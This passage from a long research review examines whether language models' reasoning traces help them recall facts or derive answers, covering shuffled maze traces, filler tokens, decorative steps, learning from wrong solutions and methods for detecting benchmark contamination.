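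Some of the gap between encoded and known facts also comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four others. Suppose, for illustration, that a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others. It would appear to have encoded 99% of the facts but to know only 66% of them. The actual effect should be smaller, because a model that fails one wording of a question will often fail the other too. The definitions also cannot explain why traces help, since the model answers the same four questions with and without a trace.

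### Does the trace retrieve the fact or infer it?

Models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts the models had not encoded, Calderon and colleagues report a recovery rate of 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The second range fits their detailed results better, since the published percentages for GPT-5-mini imply about 19%. The strongest models had few unencoded facts to test, with only about 40 for Gemini-3-Pro.

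Models trained to reason became more consistently correct with a trace, so more varied answers cannot be the whole explanation. The Gemma3 models had no such training and wrote traces only because they were prompted to. With a trace, they were more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight attempts but less likely to be right nearly every time. Writing more text may therefore not be enough to produce reliable recall, although the two groups of models also differ in size and training data.

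Inference from other facts is harder to rule out. A model that has not stored where Oasis played its first concert might still infer that it was at the Boardwalk, if it remembers that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk, a Manchester club, hosted new bands. The much higher recovery rate for encoded facts fits recall better, but it does not exclude inference, because a model that never learned a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Calderon and colleagues prefer recall as the simpler explanation, because their questions need only one step and a model that has stored the answer does not need to derive it.

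### Asking for a fact backwards

Language models that learn "A is B" often cannot recall A when given B, a problem known as the reversal curse. For example, a model may recall who played bass in Love and Money but not which band Bobby Paterson helped form. Without a reasoning trace, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of encoded facts in the order of the original text but only 74% in reverse. With a trace, the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2.

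Calderon and colleagues argue that the models have stored the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. They base this on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, in which the models could recognize answers that they could not produce. In this format, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine.

But a model can solve a reverse multiple-choice question without any backward link. It can recall who played bass in each listed band and pick the band that matches. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, found that traces can work similarly without a list of options. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash facts about fictional celebrities. For the 30 names they later tested, the training text always gave the name before the description. They then trained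 the model to write traces and asked it for the name that matched a description.

Without a reasoning trace, the model failed even with 16 attempts, but with a trace it sometimes succeeded. In one successful trace, it was looking for the name of a record-breaking free-diver who had swum with a mythical Kraken. It recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and many others, and rejected each because the description did not fit. Each fact was recalled from name to description, the direction the model had learned. The method also required the model to generate the right name as a candidate, so the researchers had trained it to produce names from the set at random.

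Such a trace combines recall with a simple kind of derivation, because the model recalls each description and then checks it against the question to find the answer. The method was unreliable, and the model did much better when it was given the training text to read. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that traces do not let a model directly reverse a fact. On questions that required combining two newly learned facts, however, writing a trace worked about as well as having the text.

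The two studies may cover different situations. Many facts on Wikipedia also appear elsewhere in the opposite order, so a model could have learned both directions but have more trouble recalling one of them. If a model has seen a fact in only one order, it may have no backward link to recall.

### Training models to recall

Most reasoning models learned to write traces by training on mathematics and code, which may not have taught them to write traces that help them recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Melody Ma and John Hewitt first added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already wrote traces. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions rose by an average of 0.8 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell slightly for three models and rose for the fourth, GPT-5.2. Ma and Hewitt infer that the models had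 not been writing the traces most useful for recall.

They then trained one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the content of the trace. The model's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches. On the very difficult SimpleQA, it barely changed, from 3.5% to 4.1%. These figures allow for differences in wording. Under exact matching, the TriviaQA score rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that increase probably came from learning to give the answer in the expected form.

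As a comparison, Ma and Hewitt trained the original model to imitate its own successful traces, which raised its TriviaQA score only to 63.8%. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than teach the model to copy good examples. But the traces it produced after reinforcement learning were not obviously better. Their average length grew from 94 tokens to 107, and where the model corrected an earlier mistake, it often just stated the right answer sooner.

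Training may also have improved recall itself rather than the traces. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on three models that had to answer immediately, with no reasoning trace. They removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions. Accuracy still rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. On Natural Questions, one model went from 30.2% to 46.4%. Asking the models to reason step by step without this training helped less, and not consistently.

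Repeated sampling suggests that this training made stored answers easier to produce. After training, a model needed only one or two attempts to do as well as it had in 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, the gap between the trained and untrained models narrowed substantially. Yang and colleagues also looked at test questions that a model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts before training. After training, it got 6–13% of them right on the first attempt.

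That finding also affects how to read the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, who stopped at 100 samples. An answer that never appears in 100 attempts may be very unlikely rather than impossible for the model to produce, so a safety test that relies on failed attempts could miss knowledge the model still has. Traces seem to do more than this training in one respect, since their advantage often grew with the number of attempts, up to 100. But the two studies used different models and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

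### From facts to mathematics and code

These experiments are good evidence for the weak form of the retrieval-cue hypothesis, but they don't settle the strong form, because there is far more to derive in mathematics and programming than in recalling simple facts.

The size of the benefit can also differ greatly between tasks. In Ma and Hewitt's experiments, writing a trace raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 25.9% to 80.9% on MATH. Factual priming might contribute to the gain on MATH, for instance if the model recalls a useful theorem, but the trivia results don't show how much.

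Results from repeated sampling in mathematics and code also do not apply directly to recalling facts. Gekhman and colleagues note that in those fields, models trained to reason usually beat the same models before that training when each has a few attempts, but not when each has many. Those studies compared a model before and after training, with both versions writing traces, whereas Gekhman and colleagues, whose finding seems to be the reverse, compared a single model with and without a trace. The mathematics and code results are therefore weak evidence about what the trace itself contributes.

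## Experiments that change the trace or the training data

Researchers can test what a trace contributes in mathematics or planning by corrupting it, replacing it, or training a model on traces that make no sense. If the model uses the written steps to reach its answer, it should do worse, or its answer should change to match the altered steps.

### Traces for the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes, a task in which a program can check every step. Each maze is a 30 by 30 grid in which some cells are walls. The model receives the positions of the walls, the start and the goal, and must produce a list of moves from start to goal.

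The traces came from A*, a standard search method. A* keeps an open list of cells to explore and always picks the cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Whenever the search adds a cell to the open list, or finishes with a cell and closes it, it records the cell's coordinates and these two numbers. The full record is the trace.

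The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. One model's training data contained only mazes and their solutions. For other models, the data also included a correct trace before each solution. For another group, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze was followed by a trace from a different maze and then its own correct solution.

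A checking program then replayed the trained models' traces. It rejected a trace that entered a wall, closed a cell that was not on the open list, never reached the goal, or led to a different path from the one in the model's answer. The table gives the percentage of mazes the models solved, out of 1,000 new mazes of each type.

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
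|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, shuffled traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, shuffled traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The columns are named after methods of generating mazes. The first three produce mazes without loops, while the other two allow loops and open spaces. When the training mazes were generated with Wilson's method, models trained on shuffled traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones. When they were generated with random walls, the models trained on shuffled traces did better. None of the traces those models produced passed the check.

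Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct random-wall traces from 56.2% to 89.1% on random-wall mazes. But the share of its correct solutions that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

As with the lists of cup swaps, there are too many possible mazes for the models to have memorized the solutions. The models trained on shuffled traces also cannot have read the path off their traces, which described other mazes, so they must have found it through processing that does not appear in the text. This is consistent with the traces acting as a computational buffer, but Valmeekam and colleagues did not compare shuffled traces with filler of the same length. The models may also have learned something useful from the traces during training, such as which cells are neighbours.

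The results are weaker evidence against written derivations than they first appear. When the model trained on correct Wilson traces solved a new Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. But in a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of the correct solutions followed a valid trace.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. It solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes after training on solutions alone, 100% after training with correct traces and 98.0% with shuffled ones. On depth-first mazes, the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. Valmeekam and colleagues consider this largely consistent with their main result, because the model trained with shuffled traces still did far better than the model before fine-tuning. But it did worse than the model trained on solutions alone on four of the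 five maze types. So in the model most like those in ordinary use, meaningless traces had no clear benefit, while correct traces helped considerably on some mazes.

### Dots, counting and invented tokens

Replacing the trace with filler is a simpler way to test whether extra tokens help regardless of their meaning. In 2022 and 2023, researchers found that language models gained nothing from a string of dots before the answer. In 2024 a team at New York University showed that models could learn to use the dots with special training. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that the dots could then replace a readable trace.

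Some later models benefit without such training. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, with smaller models usually gaining more. The effect depended on the type of filler, and more than 64 copies of a padding token, which normally fills unused space, severely lowered accuracy in most of the models.

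*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested larger models on tasks such as recalling two numerical facts and adding them. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. The buffer explanation predicts this, because a token can draw only on the text before it, so filler that precedes the question cannot help process it.

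Neither of those models had learned to write traces through reinforcement learning, but researchers have also reported gains in reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Gemini-2.5-Flash's improvement on factual questions from repeating "Let me think." is consistent with these reports.

Filler does not always help. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every type of filler helped the model Qwen3-235B count variables, but none helped with an arithmetic task on which it scored close to zero. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while names of animals, fruits or colours reduced it almost to zero. The model did better with ordinary traces than with any filler. Text unrelated to the problem can therefore interfere with the answer, and a test with only one kind of filler may give a misleading estimate of the buffer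 effect.

Tokens without a human meaning can also acquire a function. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained it to write a sequence of up to 128 of them instead of a verbal trace. Early in training, the model could use a written solution when producing the new tokens, but only the question and the new tokens when producing the answer. Any information from the solution that it used in the answer therefore had to pass through the new tokens.

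On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reached 90.8% with these invented tokens and 92.6% with verbal traces, which made its responses more than eleven times as long. Training the model with identical "pause" tokens instead lowered its accuracy from 82.4% before any training to 78.6%, so the number of tokens cannot explain the gain. Shuffling the invented tokens lowered accuracy by about eight points, so their order carried information too. The tokens resemble the private code that Levy and colleagues imagined on their whiteboard. A reader still can't tell whether such a code records intermediate results or helps the model recall a familiar method.

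### Models that copy the nearest pattern

The maze experiments show that a model can solve new problems without valid written steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied the opposite case, in which a model writes plausible steps but cannot solve a slightly unfamiliar problem. They argue that traces work by reproducing patterns from the training data and fail as problems move away from those patterns.

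One experiment trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, using two operations. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPL into NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPL into PPLA. Each problem consists of a string and two operations to apply in order. The trace gives the string after the first operation, and the answer gives it after both.

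The researchers then varied how much the test problems differed from the training problems. They also fine-tuned two pre-trained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data. The table shows how often the trace and the answer were both exactly right.

| Test problems | Small model | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of operations seen in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
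| A new pair of familiar operations | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| A pair with one unfamiliar operation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only unfamiliar operations | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After training on three of the four possible pairs, a small model always wrote the correct intermediate string for the fourth, but almost never the correct answer. For example, moving each letter of APPL 13 places through the alphabet, twice, should give NCCY and then APPL again. Zhao and colleagues found that the model instead follows the most similar pair from its training, which here would turn NCCY into CCYN.

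A model could also get the right answer from the wrong trace. The researchers trained one to shift each letter along the alphabet and then rotate the string, and tested it on the opposite order. Its traces were always wrong, but its answers were always right because these two operations give the same result in either order. When the researchers replaced the alphabet shift with writing the string backwards, the order did affect the result, and both the traces and the answers were wrong every time.

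Changes in length had similar effects. A model trained on strings of four letters got no strings of two, three, five or six letters exactly right, and it tended to add or drop letters to reach the length it was trained on. LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned on problems with two operations, solved no problems with one or three operations. Qwen3-14B solved 0.26% of the problems with three.

To change the format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. With 5% noise, accuracy fell from 100% to 32.3% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10.0% for Qwen3-14B. With 30% noise, it was close to zero for both. Some of this noise deletes or replaces letters of the string itself, which makes the original impossible to recover, so part of the decline may not be a failure of reasoning.

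Zhao and colleagues support their view with a bound on the error that a model makes on test problems:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_train is the average error on n training examples, B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures how much the test and training problems differ, from 0 to 1. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. It is only an upper limit on the error, so it does not show that a model must fail on unfamiliar problems. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B, which the error can never exceed. The case for the "mirage" therefore depends on the experiments.

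### How far the small experiments generalize

Results from a tiny model trained on letter puzzles may not apply to a large model trained on much of the internet. A model that sees only three pairs of operations can do well in training by memorizing each pair, so training does little to teach it that operations can combine freely. Memorization is much less practical for a large model, which sees a vast number of combinations.

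Zhao and colleagues reply that the pattern held for models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and for two architectures, and that the fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B failed similarly. Before fine-tuning, those two models had given random answers to the puzzles, so they had probably not learned the task elsewhere. These results are good evidence that size alone does not prevent the problem. But the researchers fine-tuned the large models on the same narrow data, so the result may show mainly what narrow fine-tuning does. The experiment does not test how well a model uses operations it learned from varied text.

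Their own results also suggest that variety matters. Models handled new string lengths better when the training text came in segments of differing effective length. Adding examples of an unfamiliar pair, at a share of only about 0.015%, was enough for a model to learn it quickly. Even a small model can combine familiar steps into new answers, as the transformer that Prystawski and colleagues trained from scratch did when its training samples covered many overlapping groups of variables.

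Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that brittleness may be subtler and more dependent on the task in realistic settings, and that it is hard to measure how unfamiliar a question is when companies keep their training data secret. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine also acknowledged that failures in small, open models may not carry over to the newest systems. The experiments show that a fluent trace can come from copying a pattern, but they don't measure how often this happens in a leading model.

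### Learning from wrong solutions

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Shape of Thought* that correct solutions are not always the best training material, which suggests that the meaning of the steps is not all that matters. They had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, write solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions with right answers, those with wrong answers, or correct solutions written by humans.

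Training on wrong solutions often worked better than training on human ones. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B scored 29% with human solutions, 38% with the larger model's right solutions and 40% with its wrong ones. This comparison used only 594 examples of each kind, because the larger model made few mistakes on these problems.

One explanation is that the generated solutions were closer to what the smaller models would write themselves, and so easier to learn from. To test this, the researchers had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. On MATH, the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%.

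Another explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many good steps. The researchers read ten such solutions from the larger model and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with the right answer and found four fundamentally flawed. They therefore asked the model for completely flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these into the training data in increasing proportions.

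| Training solutions for Gemma-2-2B | Accuracy on MATH | Error at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17% | 0.86 |
| Generated, right answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Generated, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| Right answers, with 25% completely flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| Right answers, with 50% completely flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| Right answers, with 75% completely flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| All completely flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

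The last column shows how poorly the model predicted the solutions before learning from them, a rough measure of how unfamiliar the text was. All the generated solutions were about equally familiar, yet accuracy fell from 23% to 8% as their content got worse. The model had scored 12% without examples or fine-tuning, so the completely flawed solutions lowered its accuracy. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, solutions with right answers led to 34–38% accuracy, compared with 16–21% for solutions with wrong answers.

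Style and content therefore both matter. The final answers may explain why these results differ from the maze results. A shuffled maze trace always came before the correct path, so the model could learn to ignore the trace's content. A completely flawed solution ends in a wrong answer, which the model also learns to imitate. The maze experiments offer some support for this explanation. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, perhaps because the model could not consistently use the traces or ignore them, and then recovered as the proportion of shuffled traces grew.

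### Right answers after a wrong trace

People often take a correct answer after a faulty trace as a sign that the model memorized it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* by inserting arithmetic errors into traces, using Qwen3-4B and three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers started the model's trace with the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 and let it continue. The 32-billion-parameter model subtracted 6 from 16 and concluded that Janet earns $20. After closing its trace, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves nine eggs to sell, and gave the correct answer of $18.

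The R1 models gave a right answer after a wrong trace for 55–78% of the altered GSM8K problems and 41–59% of harder competition problems. On GSM8K they corrected the error within the trace less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B was much more likely to correct the error within the trace, but it reached the right answer after a wrong trace in about a fifth of the GSM8K cases.

GSM8K is public, so the models might have memorized its answers. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new names, numbers and settings. For example, a problem about Janet's eggs became one about Carlos, who has 30 oranges, keeps 6, juices 8 and sells the rest for $1 each. The R1 models still recovered in 69–72% of cases, and Qwen3-4B in 49%. The models could not have recalled the new answers, but they could have recalled a solution template, because the rewritten problems kept the original sequence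 of steps.

The models might also have ignored the faulty trace and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues argue against this, because the 32-billion-parameter model recovered in 67% of GSM8K cases with the question hidden, compared with 74% with it visible. But in the published example, the faulty trace repeats all the numbers needed for a fresh calculation, and the model's final answer sets that calculation out in full, so the answer in effect contains a second trace. Whether the model noticed the error or simply started again, it did not need to remember the result.

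In Janet's case, the trace is evidence against simple recall. If the model had retrieved a stored answer of $18, we might expect it to reach $18 despite the false sum. Instead, it used the 6 in the next step and the resulting 10 in the step after that, as it would if each written result fed into the next.

A wrong trace with a right answer therefore does not by itself prove memorization. The model may have solved the problem again in its answer, or done the necessary processing without writing it down, as the maze models did. Errors can also cancel out. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a student who must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. Gemma-2-27B correctly counted three ways to take both mathematics courses. It then wrongly counted the same three ways twice more, once as algebra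 with another mathematics course and once as geometry with another, and left out the six ways with only one mathematics course. Its total was still nine, the correct answer. The errors may have cancelled by luck, or the model may have memorized the answer, since the problem comes from a public set. The same caution applies when a deployed model solves a contest problem after a wrong derivation.

Such recoveries are much rarer when the errors are the model's own. On the original GSM8K problems, the 32-billion-parameter model gave a right answer after a wrong trace in 0.5% of cases and a wrong answer after a wrong trace in 5%. This is probably because researchers can insert errors into problems that are easy for the model, whereas its own errors tend to occur on problems that are hard for it. The high recovery rates therefore show that a model can recover from a wrong trace, but they don't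 measure how often it does so in normal use.

### Steps with little effect on the answer

Researchers can also measure the causal effect of a single step by changing only that step and seeing how much the model's answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses this idea to give each step a True Thinking Score. Steps with a score near zero are "decorative", meaning that they look useful but hardly influence the answer.

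The study covered eleven models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. In Kimi-K2.6, one of the leading open models, more than 30% of the steps on MATH problems scored 0.005 or less. Quanta Magazine reports that across the models, 30–60% of steps had minimal causal effect. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, performance stayed largely the same.

That last test matters because steps can be redundant. If a trace states the same result twice, changing one statement may have no effect even though the model depends on the result. Removing many steps at once reduces this problem because it can remove both statements.

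A decorative step does not necessarily mean that the model recalled its answer. A model may restate the question, or check a sum that was already right, and that check could have changed the answer if the sum had been wrong. A strong causal effect does not prove derivation either. Deleting the list of earlier kings of Nepal would change the model's answer about the tenth, although the list was a reminder rather than part of a derivation. To tell a cue from a derivation, researchers also have to test whether the new answer follows from the altered step, as it did in Janet's trace.

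## Contamination studies: finding test answers in training data

Several of these experiments used GSM8K and MATH, public test sets that have been on the web since 2021. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, so a model's training data may include the test questions and perhaps the answers. Contamination studies look for this overlap and try to measure how much it raised the model's score.

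### What can leak

In the simplest case, the training data contain a test question word for word and its answer. They may instead contain a paraphrase of the question, or an answer key without the questions. Reasoning models can also learn from another model's worked solutions to test questions. In reinforcement learning, a test question may serve as a practice problem, so the model is rewarded for giving the right answer even though it is never shown that answer.

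Some of these leaks are easier to detect than others. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) continued training a small model on ordinary text mixed with 200 reading-comprehension questions, each repeated four times. In separate runs, the questions appeared verbatim, as paraphrases, with their words shuffled, or as answers alone. Verbatim copies changed the model's behaviour most, followed by paraphrases and then shuffled text. The apparent signal from answers alone was only drift in the baseline, as a comparison with clean training runs showed. An auditor could therefore easily miss a leaked answer key, even though it contains the answers a model would need to recall.

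### Searching the data and testing the model

The most direct check is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's for shared strings of 50 characters. Some developers publish the results of these searches, but outsiders usually can't run them because most companies keep their training data secret.

Outsiders have to test the model instead. Pre-training raises the probability of the text the model sees, so a passage from the training data should be unusually predictable. For a text x of T tokens, one common score is the average negative log-probability:

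S(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The score is about 0.11 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, and about 1.61 if it gives every token a probability of 0.2. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) describes the usual decision rule, in which the auditor chooses a threshold λ and classifies the text as training data if its score S(x) is below λ.

A model can assign high probability to text it was not trained on, which makes memorized text harder to detect. One variant, Min-K%, therefore averages only the least probable tokens, assuming that memorized text contains few very improbable ones. Other variants compare the text's score with its score under a second model. Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random item from the training data above a random item outside it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

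A signal too weak to classify one question may still help detect contamination when combined across a whole test set. *LLM Dataset Inference* computes several scores for each item in the suspect set and in a second set that the model has certainly not seen. It uses some of the items to learn how best to combine the scores, then tests on other items whether the suspect set looks significantly more like training data. Another method, CoDeC, measures how predictable each item is to the model, alone and after another item from the same set. Seeing another item usually makes unfamiliar material more predictable because it shows the format. If it often makes items less predictable, the model probably already knew the set. The contamination score is the share of items that become less predictable.

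Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried these two methods and a third on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 checks (60%) gave the correct result. One experiment paired models with sets of texts in 32 combinations, and in half of them the model had trained on the texts. Dataset inference was right about 28 of the 32. CoDeC flagged them all, including the 16 in which the model had not trained on the texts, because the seen and unseen texts were so similar. Dataset inference, by contrast, can wrongly indicate exposure when the comparison set differs in style from the suspect set.

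### Completing half a question

Researchers usually test for verbatim recall by having a model complete a passage, and the same method works on test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which many researchers use for experiments on mathematical reasoning.

One question in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. When given only the first 40% of the question, which stops before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word and then reasoned its way to the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, turned the same opening into a multiple-choice question about divisors.

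The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly when it saw the first 60%.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets appeared after the release of Qwen2.5, so the models cannot have seen them in training. Minerva Math dates from 2022, so a test can be public for years without a model memorizing its wording. A longer opening can also raise the completion rate. Given the first 80% of each question, even Llama3.1-8B completed 10% of AIME 2025, presumably because few words were left to guess.

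Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions when shown only the first 60% of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, the two models correctly answered 2.0% and 1.0%, respectively.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completions of truncated questions are strong evidence that it had stored many of the questions, but weaker evidence that it had stored the answers. Once a model has restored the missing 2²⁴, it can find the answer by counting the divisors of 24 that are greater than 1. The model answered about as many truncated questions as it completed, which would happen whether it solved the questions it recalled or recalled their solutions too. Wu and colleagues suspect that it had seen solutions, because its responses contained well-organized reasoning and valid Python code that was never run. But a model that is good at mathematics might write the same things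 after recalling only the question.

### Why random rewards seemed to improve reasoning

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain a strange result that Rulin Shao and colleagues had reported earlier in 2025. Reinforcement learning improved Qwen's scores on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, but the same training did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on MATH-500 and got the same result.

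The researchers had started Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a chat template it had not learned to use, which lowered its initial score. Much of the apparent gain was a return to the score it could already reach without the template.

To rule out contamination, the researchers then generated new arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained the model on problems with five and ten steps and gave partial credit for close answers because many correct answers were long decimals. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, its gains were small and unstable, and faded as problems got longer. When the researchers reversed the rewards, performance collapsed.

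Their explanation for the gains on MATH-500 depends on clipping, which limits how far each training update can move a token's probability. Clipping takes effect when the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Random rewards push the probability up as often as down, so the effects cancel out inside that range. Outside it, clipping leaves only the pushes back towards the range.

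Clipping affects likely and less likely tokens differently. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the probability can cross either one. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only correct it upwards. Random rewards therefore make likely tokens even more likely. On MATH-500, the correct answers were already likely, and Wu and colleagues argue that this was because the model had memorized them.

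But the mechanism requires only that the model be confident, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also be confident about a school problem because it is good at such problems, and much less confident about a ten-step calculation with a long decimal answer. The two sets differ in difficulty as well as in contamination. A fairer comparison would use new word problems that are as easy for the model as those in MATH-500.

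Shao and colleagues instead proposed that random rewards bring out Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. Wu and colleagues counter that the model's responses to MATH-500 changed little during training. The textual overlap between responses before and after training with random rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the new calculations. The higher overlap on MATH-500 is consistent with recall, but the responses of a model that already gave its method a high probability would also change very little.

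The new calculations are clearer evidence against the strong form of the retrieval-cue hypothesis. As with the mazes, the model cannot have memorized the answers, yet training with correct rewards made it better at finding them. So the same model that had memorized much of MATH-500 could also learn to work out new answers.

### Duplicates that share no wording

A training example can reveal the solution to a test problem without sharing any of its wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such an example a semantic duplicate. By the paper's definition, learning to solve the training example is enough to solve the test problem. For instance, one test problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a function that does the same job with different names and a different method.

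The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all of its training data. They searched everything from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pre-training data. They used a separate model to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so they could find the training examples closest to each test problem. A language model then judged whether the closest examples were real duplicates.

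The study found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. The MBPP result is robust because the judge accepted about 40% of the close matches as duplicates, far more than its error rate could explain. The CodeForces figure is less certain. A problem counted as duplicated if any of several hundred candidates passed, so even a few errors per thousand could add many false cases. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs to reduce this risk.

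Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied the same filter to the duplicates they had found, it removed only 5.8% of those for CodeForces and 0.1% of those for MBPP. Together, all the published filters they tried removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Filtering had also missed exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. The developers have since corrected this.

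It is debatable whether all of this should count as contamination. Flattening a list is a standard exercise that appears many times in any large collection of code. A model that learns it there has learned a general procedure, and learning such procedures is much of what people mean by learning to program.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split each test in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, paired with traces written by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a control test from a related field. The table gives accuracy in per cent. It shows results for only one of several kinds of semantic duplicate for ZebraLogic and for MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems.

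| Test and type of duplicate | Before training | Duplicated half | Other half | Control test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
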